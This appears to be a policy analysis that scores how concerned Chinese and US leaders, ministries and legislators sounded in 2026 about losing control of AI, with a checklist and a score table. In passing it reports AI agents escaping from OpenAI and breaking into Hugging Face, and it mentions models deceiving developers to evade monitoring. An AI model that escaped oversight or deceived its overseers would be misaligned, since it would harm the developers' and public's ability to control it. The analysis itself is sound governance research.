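Official optimism is a subtler pressure on what people say in public. The government's "AI+" plan aims for AI to penetrate more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and people whose budgets depend on the plan have good reason to sound optimistic. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". Gao may well believe this, but he would have had reason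 to say it even if he didn't. Opinion among specialists may also be milder than the official line. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject the idea outright.

Statements aimed at foreigners can overstate concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, quotes Xi's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". He was addressing an international forum, where leaders benefit from sounding responsible, and MIRI was collecting statements that showed willingness to cooperate. Such a statement is better evidence of real concern if the speaker says the same thing at home. Xi did so when, according to The New York Times, he told a meeting of Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control".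 He therefore doesn't express concern only to foreigners, although the English phrase could refer to either runaway AI or social disorder.

### What distorts statements in the United States

Americans can contradict their government more safely than people in China can, but many of them have a commercial interest in what they say about AI. Fang (2026) reports in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous will AI really be?") that the head of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI agents broke into in July after escaping, compared AI developers' warnings to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. The objection has some force, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying. But a salesman who profits from a warning can still sincerely believe it. The desire for publicity explains vague remarks about AI's terrible power fairly well. It is a weaker explanation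 when a company asks for a specific rule that would hold back its own models, though the company could still benefit if the rule hurt smaller rivals more.

Companies also use fear of China to seek funding and oppose regulation. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, described the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take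 the lead on AI".

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Someone who thinks loss of control is nonsense could say that, and so could someone who fears it but fears China more. Rejecting one remedy is therefore not enough to justify a score of 0. We also need to know how the person talks about the risk itself.

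Elections give politicians another motive for what they say about AI. Before the 2026 midterms, Meta launched two super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums, to influence AI policy in California and elect sympathetic state candidates. If a candidate starts praising light regulation when such money arrives, the praise is weak evidence of what they believe about AI. Warnings about AI are more convincing when a politician keeps making them after donors or party leaders object.

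### Why silence is weak evidence

People sometimes express a preference in public that differs from the one they would express without social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition. In Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), an interview with Kuran, the host distinguishes keeping quiet from pretending to believe the opposite. A worried Chinese executive might do either, by avoiding the subject or by praising rapid development with apparent enthusiasm.

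An executive's silence is weaker evidence that he is unworried in a country where worried executives rarely speak out. Suppose half the executives in each of two countries worry about losing control of AI, and those who don't worry never bring it up. If 80% of the worried executives in the first country speak out, the chance that a silent executive there is worried is about 17%. If only 10% of worried executives in the second country speak out, the chance is about 47%, barely below the 50% we started with.

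Chinese company heads are probably closer to the second case. Yaqiu Wang points to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who largely vanished from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. But Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, so a company can work on a danger that its leader never discusses publicly.

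Most people who stay quiet may simply be busy or unconcerned, so we can't assume they are secretly frightened. Preference falsification can also lead people to express worry they don't feel, for example when officials start talking about human control because Xi has. Outsiders have few ways to check because, as ChinaFile observes, a researcher can't interview a Chinese leader about his personal views or read the transcripts of committee meetings.

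### Why public words still matter

This scepticism can go too far, because public words affect people, most obviously subordinates, whatever the speaker privately thinks. Howard Wang describes how Chinese leaders announce policy in set phrases, called *tifa*, which officials then repeat word for word to show loyalty. Lower Party committees hold study sessions on the leadership's decisions, and the Party checks new regulations and policy documents against Xi's speeches. If Xi says that China must prevent loss of control, an official who dismisses the idea still has good reason to put it in the next plan.

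Everyone is supposed to repeat the phrase Xi coined, so fifty officials who use it are not fifty independent signs of worry. The same expectation makes silence more informative, because an official who avoids the phrase may be quietly resisting.

Public statements can also commit the speaker, because critics can quote them later. A chief executive who has called a certain ability too dangerous to release will have to justify the decision if the company releases it. But vague statements commit people to very little. Howard Wang notes that Party phrases often combine two competing aims, such as development and security, which lets officials stress whichever suits them. The AI+ plan gives officials percentages to reach, but "human control" has no numerical target, so a local official who wants a promotion will probably focus on the percentages.

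Public statements are therefore a fair guide to what officials will write into rules and plans, but a much worse guide to whether a leader would give up an advantage to keep AI under control. To judge that, we need to look at what leaders have given up.

### A checklist

- Who speaks? Note the person's job, whether they speak for an institution, and, for a Chinese text, the rank of its outlet. Check whether they are repeating a superior's phrase.
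- To whom? Compare what the speaker tells foreigners, voters or investors with what the same person tells colleagues.
- About which risk? Look at the original wording and the proposed remedy. When an official promises "human control", ask, as Lee does of Xi, whose control that would be.
- At what cost? Find out what the speaker has given up, whether it would have happened anyway, and who gained from it. If the answer is "nothing so far", the score can't be higher than 3.

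## National leaders and those who speak for them

Neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump clearly gave up any of his country's money, time or technical lead in 2026 to keep AI under control. That rules out step 4 of the concern scale for both men, so their scores depend on what they said and when. Xi scores 2 from July onwards. Trump scores 0 in September and about 1 in November, so the gap between them is wider before their Shenzhen summit than after it. Officials in both governments also struck a different tone from their own president, so statements by a ministry or a cabinet member may not reflect the leader's view.

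### Xi's principle of human control

Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 17 with a speech in which he said AI should "always remain under human control". *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026), published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, lists the speech's four recommendations to countries: be open and drive innovation, strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable", let civilisations learn from one another, and improve global governance.

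Innovation came first in that list, and Xi spoke of AI's "huge opportunities" before its challenges. The order does not prove that he values growth more than control. But none of the four recommendations covers what an official should do when growth and control conflict, for example when a Chinese company can catch up with an American one only by releasing a system it does not fully understand.

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is weaker evidence than it looks in English. Chinese officials have long used the phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off or tamper with, so a domestically made chip can be "controllable." The remark about human control is much harder to interpret that way.

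Xi's speech earns him a 2 because it sets out a rule without saying who should do what. He called for measures to prevent loss of control but named none, so nobody could check a year later whether the right people had taken them. The case for a 3 rests on his regulators' safety frameworks and guidelines. Most of that work came before his speech, and crediting Xi with it would count it twice, once for him and once for the regulators.

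Xi has at least been consistent at home and abroad. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he took the same message to the White House on September 24 and delivered it to Trump, the listener with the most power to act on it.

Xi also had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible in Shanghai, because China wants other governments to join the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Qing Yuan says the organization began work in the city in 2026 and presents it as China's answer to the demands of developing countries.

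### Trump's move from dismissal to unease

Trump began from a very different position. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, Trump said AI would bring "more good than bad". On September 14 he went further, writing on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The New Daily, *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'*, 2026).

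The rest of the post shows what he meant by control. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that his administration had stopped AI "people", including Amodei, from doing bad things. He treated executives as the danger and a president who could discipline them as the remedy. That might work against misuse or reckless management, but it would do little about a system that had stopped obeying its developers, because prosecuting the chief executive would not shut the system down. Trump was replying to warnings about that loss of control and called them part of a "SICK conspiracy", so the post scores 0.

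On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) compared several accounts of the speech, since transcriptions differed, and found that Trump promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. The post was only eight days old, so there is no good reason to give the speech a higher score, even though a person could fear runaway AI and still distrust the UN.

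The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, which can mislead anyone who compares documents. AI researchers use the word for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and many of those who use it worry about losing control of such a system. An American official who announces talks on "super intelligence" may be thinking only of systems like chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) relays the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's own announcement of the agreement used "AI".

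On November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. This was the first statement in this series in which Trump suggested that the technology itself might be a problem.

It is debatable how much concern that shows, because "too super" could mean too powerful for people to control or too powerful for terrorists to have. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss how to define it. Trump was also describing his own summit, which gave him a reason to make the agreement sound substantial. A score of 1 seems fair. A 2 would be defensible if he was singling out loss of control, but a 3 would require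 guardrails with some known content.

His administration had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The restrictions cost American chipmakers some sales, but they do not count as a sacrifice made to keep AI under control, because they slow a rival's development rather than America's own. The usual reason for them is to keep the American lead.

The form of these statements also exaggerates the contrast between the two men. Chinese officials draft and vet Xi's speeches, while Trump often posts or answers reporters without much preparation, so Xi will look steadier even if his private views change just as much. A fairer comparison uses the same type of document from each side. In September both governments published almost identical texts about their new AI dialogue, each promising an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", so comparing only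 those texts would show no difference in concern.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Qing Yuan's essay appeared in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Its three parts cover the obstacles to governing AI worldwide, the failings of existing institutions, and remedies. A single sentence in the first part attracted foreign attention.

Qing Yuan raises the loss of human control at the end of a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. The paragraph first covers faked recordings of politicians, criminals who used AI to attack water and power systems, and military software whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then calls it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing Yuan writes, AI could develop goals that do not match human expectations,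 which might even endanger human survival.

This is loss of control in its active form and at its most severe, and it closely resembles the argument that worried Western researchers make. It is hard to mistake for a complaint about faulty software, whereas a bare mention of *shikong* can be read that way. The claim about "signs" also implies that the problem is already beginning, though Qing Yuan does not say whose models have shown them.

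The meaning of "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) is somewhat uncertain. English-speaking researchers use the term for a process in which AI systems improve AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress. The technical meaning fits better with an earlier passage, where Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessments cannot easily predict the limits of their abilities.

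According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters because similar language had already appeared at lower levels. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had mentioned loss-of-control risks that threatened human survival and a scenario of AI "breaking loose". Xi has far more authority than *Qiushi*, but his own words were milder. The essay is unusual because it was as alarming as the specialists' writing and appeared near the top of the Party press.

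Qing Yuan's remedies are much less dramatic. They include research on tools that detect risks, systems for early warning and emergency response, safety "red lines", and AI that always stays under human control. The essay does not say where the red lines should lie, and it does not ask anyone to slow down, limit the abilities of new models or submit them to outside inspection. It asks governments to leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

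That is a strange programme for someone who thinks human survival may be at stake. The sentence may have been only rhetorical, since the recommendations could stand almost unchanged without it, which is the test for a score of 1. Or Qing Yuan may take the danger seriously but think rival governments will not yet cooperate on anything harder. The essay does say that full agreement is unlikely soon and that small joint projects can build trust. A 2 is the better score because "even more alarming" also ranks this danger above the others in the paragraph, and the remedies repeat the principle of human control.

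Some people read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and the text supports them. Its byline gives no title or institution. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on opportunities and challenges and on the four recommendations, and the line about keeping AI under human control echoes Xi's July speech, but the sentence about an intelligence explosion has no similar basis in Xi's words. An official who wanted to repeat only what Xi had said could safely quote the line about human control and leave out the intelligence explosion, which is the essay's reason for it.

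On November 27 *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay with the passage on human survival intact. This shows that the editors did not regret the wording after the summit. The republication is weak evidence that the wording is spreading, since the same organisation published it both times.

### Ministries and advisers

Some of the least worried-sounding Chinese statements came from ministries in September. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry dismissed his proposed slowdown as fearmongering (see the previous section).

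The commerce ministry's complaint makes more sense given that Amodei's essay urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. A ministry responsible for trade would object to that even if all its staff feared runaway AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by *Global Times*, said that Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, while asking for restrictions to slow China down. The ministry's remark therefore gets no score, because it is evidence of the ministry's view on export controls.

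"Fearmongering" is more damaging, because the word implies that the fear is unfounded. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) links the word to Beijing's suspicion that calls to slow AI are an attempt to hold China back. If the ministry meant only the motive behind the proposal, its remark also gets no score. If it meant the danger, the remark scores 0 and contradicts Xi.

The foreign ministry's other statements suggest that its "fearmongering" remarks were about the motive. In August Sun Xiaobo, its senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On September 28, two weeks after the "fearmongering" remarks, China called its new dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The ministry is unlikely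 to have changed its mind about the danger twice in two months. It was probably answering an American company in the "fearmongering" remarks and preparing for or defending its president's diplomacy in the other statements.

Qing Yuan's essay expresses both attitudes. It warns about human survival, and a few paragraphs later it accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to split the AI industry. A researcher who quotes only one of these passages can make the author look either frightened or dismissive.

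US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more worried than Trump did in September. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in New York on November 10 that the two countries expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about how far the two sides differed on AI.

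Bessent gets a 2 for now rather than a 3. He named actions, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the planned channel for warnings or what would happen after one arrived. Without that information, an outsider cannot check whether the right people have done their job.

He said that he had begun the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), so it would be wrong to treat him as an independent voice against the president. They may have spoken differently because one was a politician talking to supporters and the other a negotiator talking to an audience interested in China. Still, a cabinet member who promises foreigners pre-release testing creates an expectation that the president's posts did not.

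Vice President JD Vance and the White House's AI advisers have been more sceptical. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That May, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. That answer deserves a 1, and it fits someone who takes the danger seriously but fears China more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would suit it. The Chinese foreign ministry used the same word eleven months later. These are Vance's and Sacks's best-known statements, but they predate the escapes and break-ins of 2026 and so don't show how either man reacted to them.

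The table gives the scores for 2026 and the main reason to doubt each one.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Score | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Xi | AI should always stay under human control | 2 | He was hosting foreign guests |
| September 14 | Trump | A smart president is the only guardrail needed | 0 | He was attacking critics |
| Mid-September | Foreign ministry | Slowdown calls are fearmongering | 0 or none | It may have meant the motive, not the danger |
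| September 14 | Commerce ministry | Amodei's essay shows a wish for hegemony | None | It was objecting to export controls |
| September 24 | Xi | AI needs safeguards that keep it under human control | 2 | He named no specific action |
| November 10 | Bessent | Human judgment should stay firmly in command | 2 | He was promoting his own talks |
| November 16 | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | AI could come to threaten human survival | 2 | The leadership has not adopted the wording |
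| November 20 | Trump | It may be too super | 1 | He did not say what the danger was |

The highest score is the same for both countries. Comparing Xi with Trump in September makes China look more worried, while comparing Bessent with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson can reverse the result.

### The talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

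Lower-ranking officials did more in September, when US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), which carries the state news agency's report, describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while these talks were going on. A researcher who scored only the president's posts would have missed the talks.

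Xi then travelled to Washington. At the White House on September 24, he urged safeguards, and Trump said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Apart from the dispute over "super intelligence", the announcements differed only on when the next exchange would take place, which was "by" November according to the White House and "in" November according to the Chinese government.

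The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers set up to prevent accidental war. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would be equally useful after a cyberattack by criminals, and it does nothing to make an escape less likely. Analysts consulted for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to get in the way.

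The presidents met for the third time in Shenzhen on November 19, around a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, along with about $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Bessent said they also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs describes China's record of the meeting as short and light on detail, so the word "guardrails" comes mainly from the American side.

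The dialogue announced in September is separate from the summit. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that its next exchange was still to come. It is unclear whether officials held that exchange as planned, and treating the presidents' agreement as its result would be a mistake. An announcement naming the participants would be useful evidence, because their jobs would show whether either side had sent AI specialists or only diplomats and trade officials. A mismatch of this kind hampered the Geneva talks in 2024.

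### Whose words predicted the outcome

If stated concern is a good guide to policy, it should have helped an observer in mid-September forecast what the two countries would agree by the end of November. They agreed to a dialogue, a warning channel and a promise of guardrails, without any known limit on what either country's companies could build.

An observer who relied on Trump's posts would have expected no agreement of any kind. That was wrong about the dialogue and the channel but right about the absence of firm limits. Relying on the Chinese ministries' attacks would have led to much the same mistake. Someone who relied on Xi's July speech would have correctly expected China to welcome talks, but might also have expected it to press for more than it seems to have obtained. The American company heads wanted a slower pace, and neither government imposed one. Their warnings may have helped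 put the subject on the agenda, but the only evidence is that the September agreement followed weeks of public alarm.

Bessent's speech on November 10 came closest to what followed, but it is not very impressive as a forecast. He was one of the negotiators, he spoke nine days before the summit, and the presidents had already agreed on the warning channel in September. He was describing an agenda, so the speech would have been just as accurate if he had privately thought the danger was nonsense.

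Using the rule about veto players works better than relying on any single speaker, because it identifies the least willing person who could block an agreement. In September that was Trump, who said publicly that he would not risk the American lead. A dialogue and a hotline did not threaten that lead, so Trump, who scored 0, and Xi, who scored 2, could both agree to them.

Governments accept measures that require little of them for many reasons, including a wish to keep trade talks friendly, so the channel is not proof that either president fears losing control of AI. A stricter test would be a guardrail that forced an American or Chinese company to hold back a finished model.

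## Legislatures and civilian regulators

A rule forcing an American company to hold back a finished model would normally need an act of Congress, while China's Cyberspace Administration (CAC) could impose one by regulation. By the American midterm elections in November 2026, neither had publicly done so out of concern about losing control of AI. Which country seems more worried depends on whether one compares legislators or regulators. Members of Congress have talked about the danger far more openly than deputies to China's National People's Congress (NPC), but Chinese regulators have published more detailed warnings about it than American federal agencies have.

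### Party leaders in Congress

The Speaker of the House largely decides which bills come to a vote, so Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker in 2026, had far more influence than an ordinary member. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports two interviews Johnson gave on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown. Johnson told CNN that he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He told NBC that the country needed guardrails "to ensure that AI doesn't run away", but that it must also keep its edge over China.

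Two days later Johnson ruled out any moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected a transnational AI agency, but said in the same conversation that developers needed independent auditors and more transparency.

Johnson gets a 2 on the concern scale. He accepted that AI must not run away and mentioned possible remedies, but he did not back a bill or set a date, so nobody could check later whether the right people had acted. A 1 would also be defensible, because he may have used "run away" loosely to mean fast progress.

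He justified leaving the matter to the companies partly by saying they could stop whenever they liked, but a company that stops alone may just lose business to its rivals. He argued more convincingly that the companies disagreed about which guardrails they wanted, and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution".

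House committees had already approved some AI bills, but as of September 17 none of the 11 counted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Saxena also describes a measure that would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, which is similar to what Johnson said he wanted.

The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, sounded more worried. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) quotes him calling for decisive action to "slow down the pace of development". He spoke after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI's own developers believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jeffries also gets a 2, because he did not say what the law should require or whom it should bind.

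Many ordinary members shared the alarm. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reports that 107 House Democrats, about half the party's House members, asked Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that the recess was due to last until early November and quotes the Democrats' admission that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI.

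They risked little by making the demand. They were in the minority seven weeks before an election, and only their opponents could schedule the vote they wanted. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that in June, when a serious bill did exist, House Democrats had signalled that they would strongly oppose it, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Some may have changed their minds over the summer, after AI agents escaped from OpenAI and the warnings became more frightening. But the election explains the demand equally well, and the public statements are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

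### A federal bill that names loss of control

The bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who have both specialised in AI policy. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), released as a discussion draft in June, lists "loss of control of such model" as one of three kinds of critical safety incident. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the failure of measures meant to reduce its risks.

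The draft also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of these ways:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
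- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first of these is misuse, and the last is the active form of loss of control. The middle one could include the passive form, since oversight can lapse without any system resisting it. An escaped model that hurt nobody would not meet the threshold for a catastrophe, but it would still be a critical safety incident. The draft's definitions do not include "loss of control," so it is unclear whether an escape that engineers reversed within an hour would count.

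Auditors would be mainly responsible for checking developers. A federal center would license independent organisations, and developers would have to hire one to judge whether they followed their own safety plans and whether those plans were good enough. Under the draft, a plan is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an auditor could accept some known risk of escape in a very useful model. Transformer noted that the June text did not require a company to follow the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

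Obernolte and Trahan get a 3 because removing their bill's references to evading control would leave auditors with less to examine, and because anyone could check a year after the bill became law whether the center had licensed auditors and developers had hired them. A 4 would require the sponsors to have given something up, such as the support of party leaders or donors. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical of the bill, but there is no clear sign that either sponsor gave anything up for it.

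Opposition to the bill is much harder to score. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Some safety groups opposed it because they thought it did too little and kept states from tightening their own laws. Some senior Republicans objected that it did not restrict states enough. A legislator who voted no might therefore be more worried about losing control of AI than one who voted yes, so a researcher would need to read the speeches as well as count the votes.

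In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It would require audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors still presented it partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

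Individual members have introduced many other bills. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens across the two chambers by mid-September. Most should not count as evidence of concern about losing control of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of major AI companies for a public wealth fund, and Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI systems process. Those bills are about who gets the money, but both men also want to curb the development of superintelligence, so the bills alone are a poor measure of how worried they are.

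### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 (Associated Press, *Democrats win House, take control of Congress*, 2026). They took seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so a comparison dated December 2026 still has to use the old one, with Johnson as Speaker.

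Congress may look more worried in January even if no legislator has changed their mind, because different people will hold the seats. The election results do not show that voters were asking for protection against runaway AI. Franzen found no single Democratic mandate on AI, and the cost of living was also a major campaign issue. The party is also divided. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) contrasts Sanders and Casar with Scott Peters, a moderate from California who called the AI discussion "pretty devoid of fact".

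Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can veto any federal AI law. The Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, so under the veto-player rule, the election did little to make a binding restraint more likely. It did more for oversight, because committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. For example, they could question company heads under oath about escaped agents.

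The new majority also allows a better test of what Democrats said in September. Jeffries is likely to be the next Speaker, although some progressives in his party have criticised him. If he schedules a vote on audits or a slowdown, he will have acted on what he said before the election. Otherwise, it will seem more likely that he said it because of the election.

### State legislators

Legislatures in three states passed bills on advanced AI while Congress was still discussing it. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. *AI #170*, an issue of Zvi's long-running AI newsletter, describes the Illinois bill as a variation on the other two that adds outside audits. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but they would not judge whether the plan is adequate,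 as they would under the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

SB 53 made companies liable for fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as the one in the Obernolte-Trahan draft and also includes evading control. Its list of reportable incidents is narrower in one respect, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The list also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have been reportable as a loss of control.

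The law mostly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents. It sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. The legislators who voted for it therefore reach a 3, but California has not gone so far as to make it illegal to build an uncontrollable model.

These laws suggest that Congress's inaction is a poor guide to what American legislators in general are willing to do. Few Republican states have gone as far, and political pressure may partly explain why. David Stauss, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, says that several Republican-controlled states have passed milder AI laws, and that the Trump administration helped kill bills in Utah and Florida. The lack of a law in Utah is therefore weak evidence that its legislators were unconcerned.

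Chinese cities and provinces can pass local rules on AI, as Shenzhen and Shanghai did in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. But a Chinese province could not openly defy Beijing the way California can defy Washington. A matched comparison should therefore list U.S. state legislators separately.

### The National People's Congress and the AI law

Reports that "China's parliament is planning an AI law" can refer to at least three kinds of document, which are easy to confuse.

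The NPC's Standing Committee, a body of around 170 members that meets about every two months, publishes a legislative plan for each five-year term and a shorter one each year. The five-year plan sorts projects by how ready they are, from drafts the committee expects to consider during the term to subjects that need more research. A subject's appearance in the plan shows that the leadership considers it a proper matter for legislation, though no one may have written a draft yet.

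The State Council, China's cabinet, uses its own annual plan to tell ministries what legislation to prepare. Its 2023 and 2024 plans listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. In the 2025 plan, it replaced that entry with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. This change is the most useful public evidence about the law's fate, because in practice the State Council's officials would write the first draft.

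Deputies' proposals carry the least weight. At the NPC's full session each March, a group of at least 30 deputies can submit a bill, and a single deputy can submit a suggestion, to which the relevant ministry must reply. Newspapers report many of these proposals, particularly those from famous deputies. In 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, called for stronger rules on AI systems that imitate people's faces and voices. His proposal, which was never a draft law, concerned misuse and shows what one businessman thought suitable to raise in public.

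Scholars have also published complete model laws, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023. English-language readers sometimes mistake these for government drafts because their numbered articles look official. The scholars hoped to influence the drafters but had no authority to start the legislative process.

By August 2026 China still had no comprehensive AI law. That month Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry spoke only of "research" into broader legislation, which suggests an early stage, well before the Standing Committee's usual two or three readings. The committee did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision as well as support for AI research. It is binding, but it does not mention AI escaping human control or give companies a specific duty to prevent it.

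The delay is weak evidence of how much deputies worry about losing control of AI. A deputy who feared this might want a law quickly, or might prefer to wait until regulators knew what to put in it. Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to economic development becoming a higher priority, but they are describing the leadership's priorities, not the deputies'.

### What the absence of dissent can show

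No NPC deputy is publicly known to have led a fight over the AI law, either for stronger protection against loss of control or for less regulation. Because the deputies have not had a bill to vote on, this doesn't show that they agree with one another or that they don't care.

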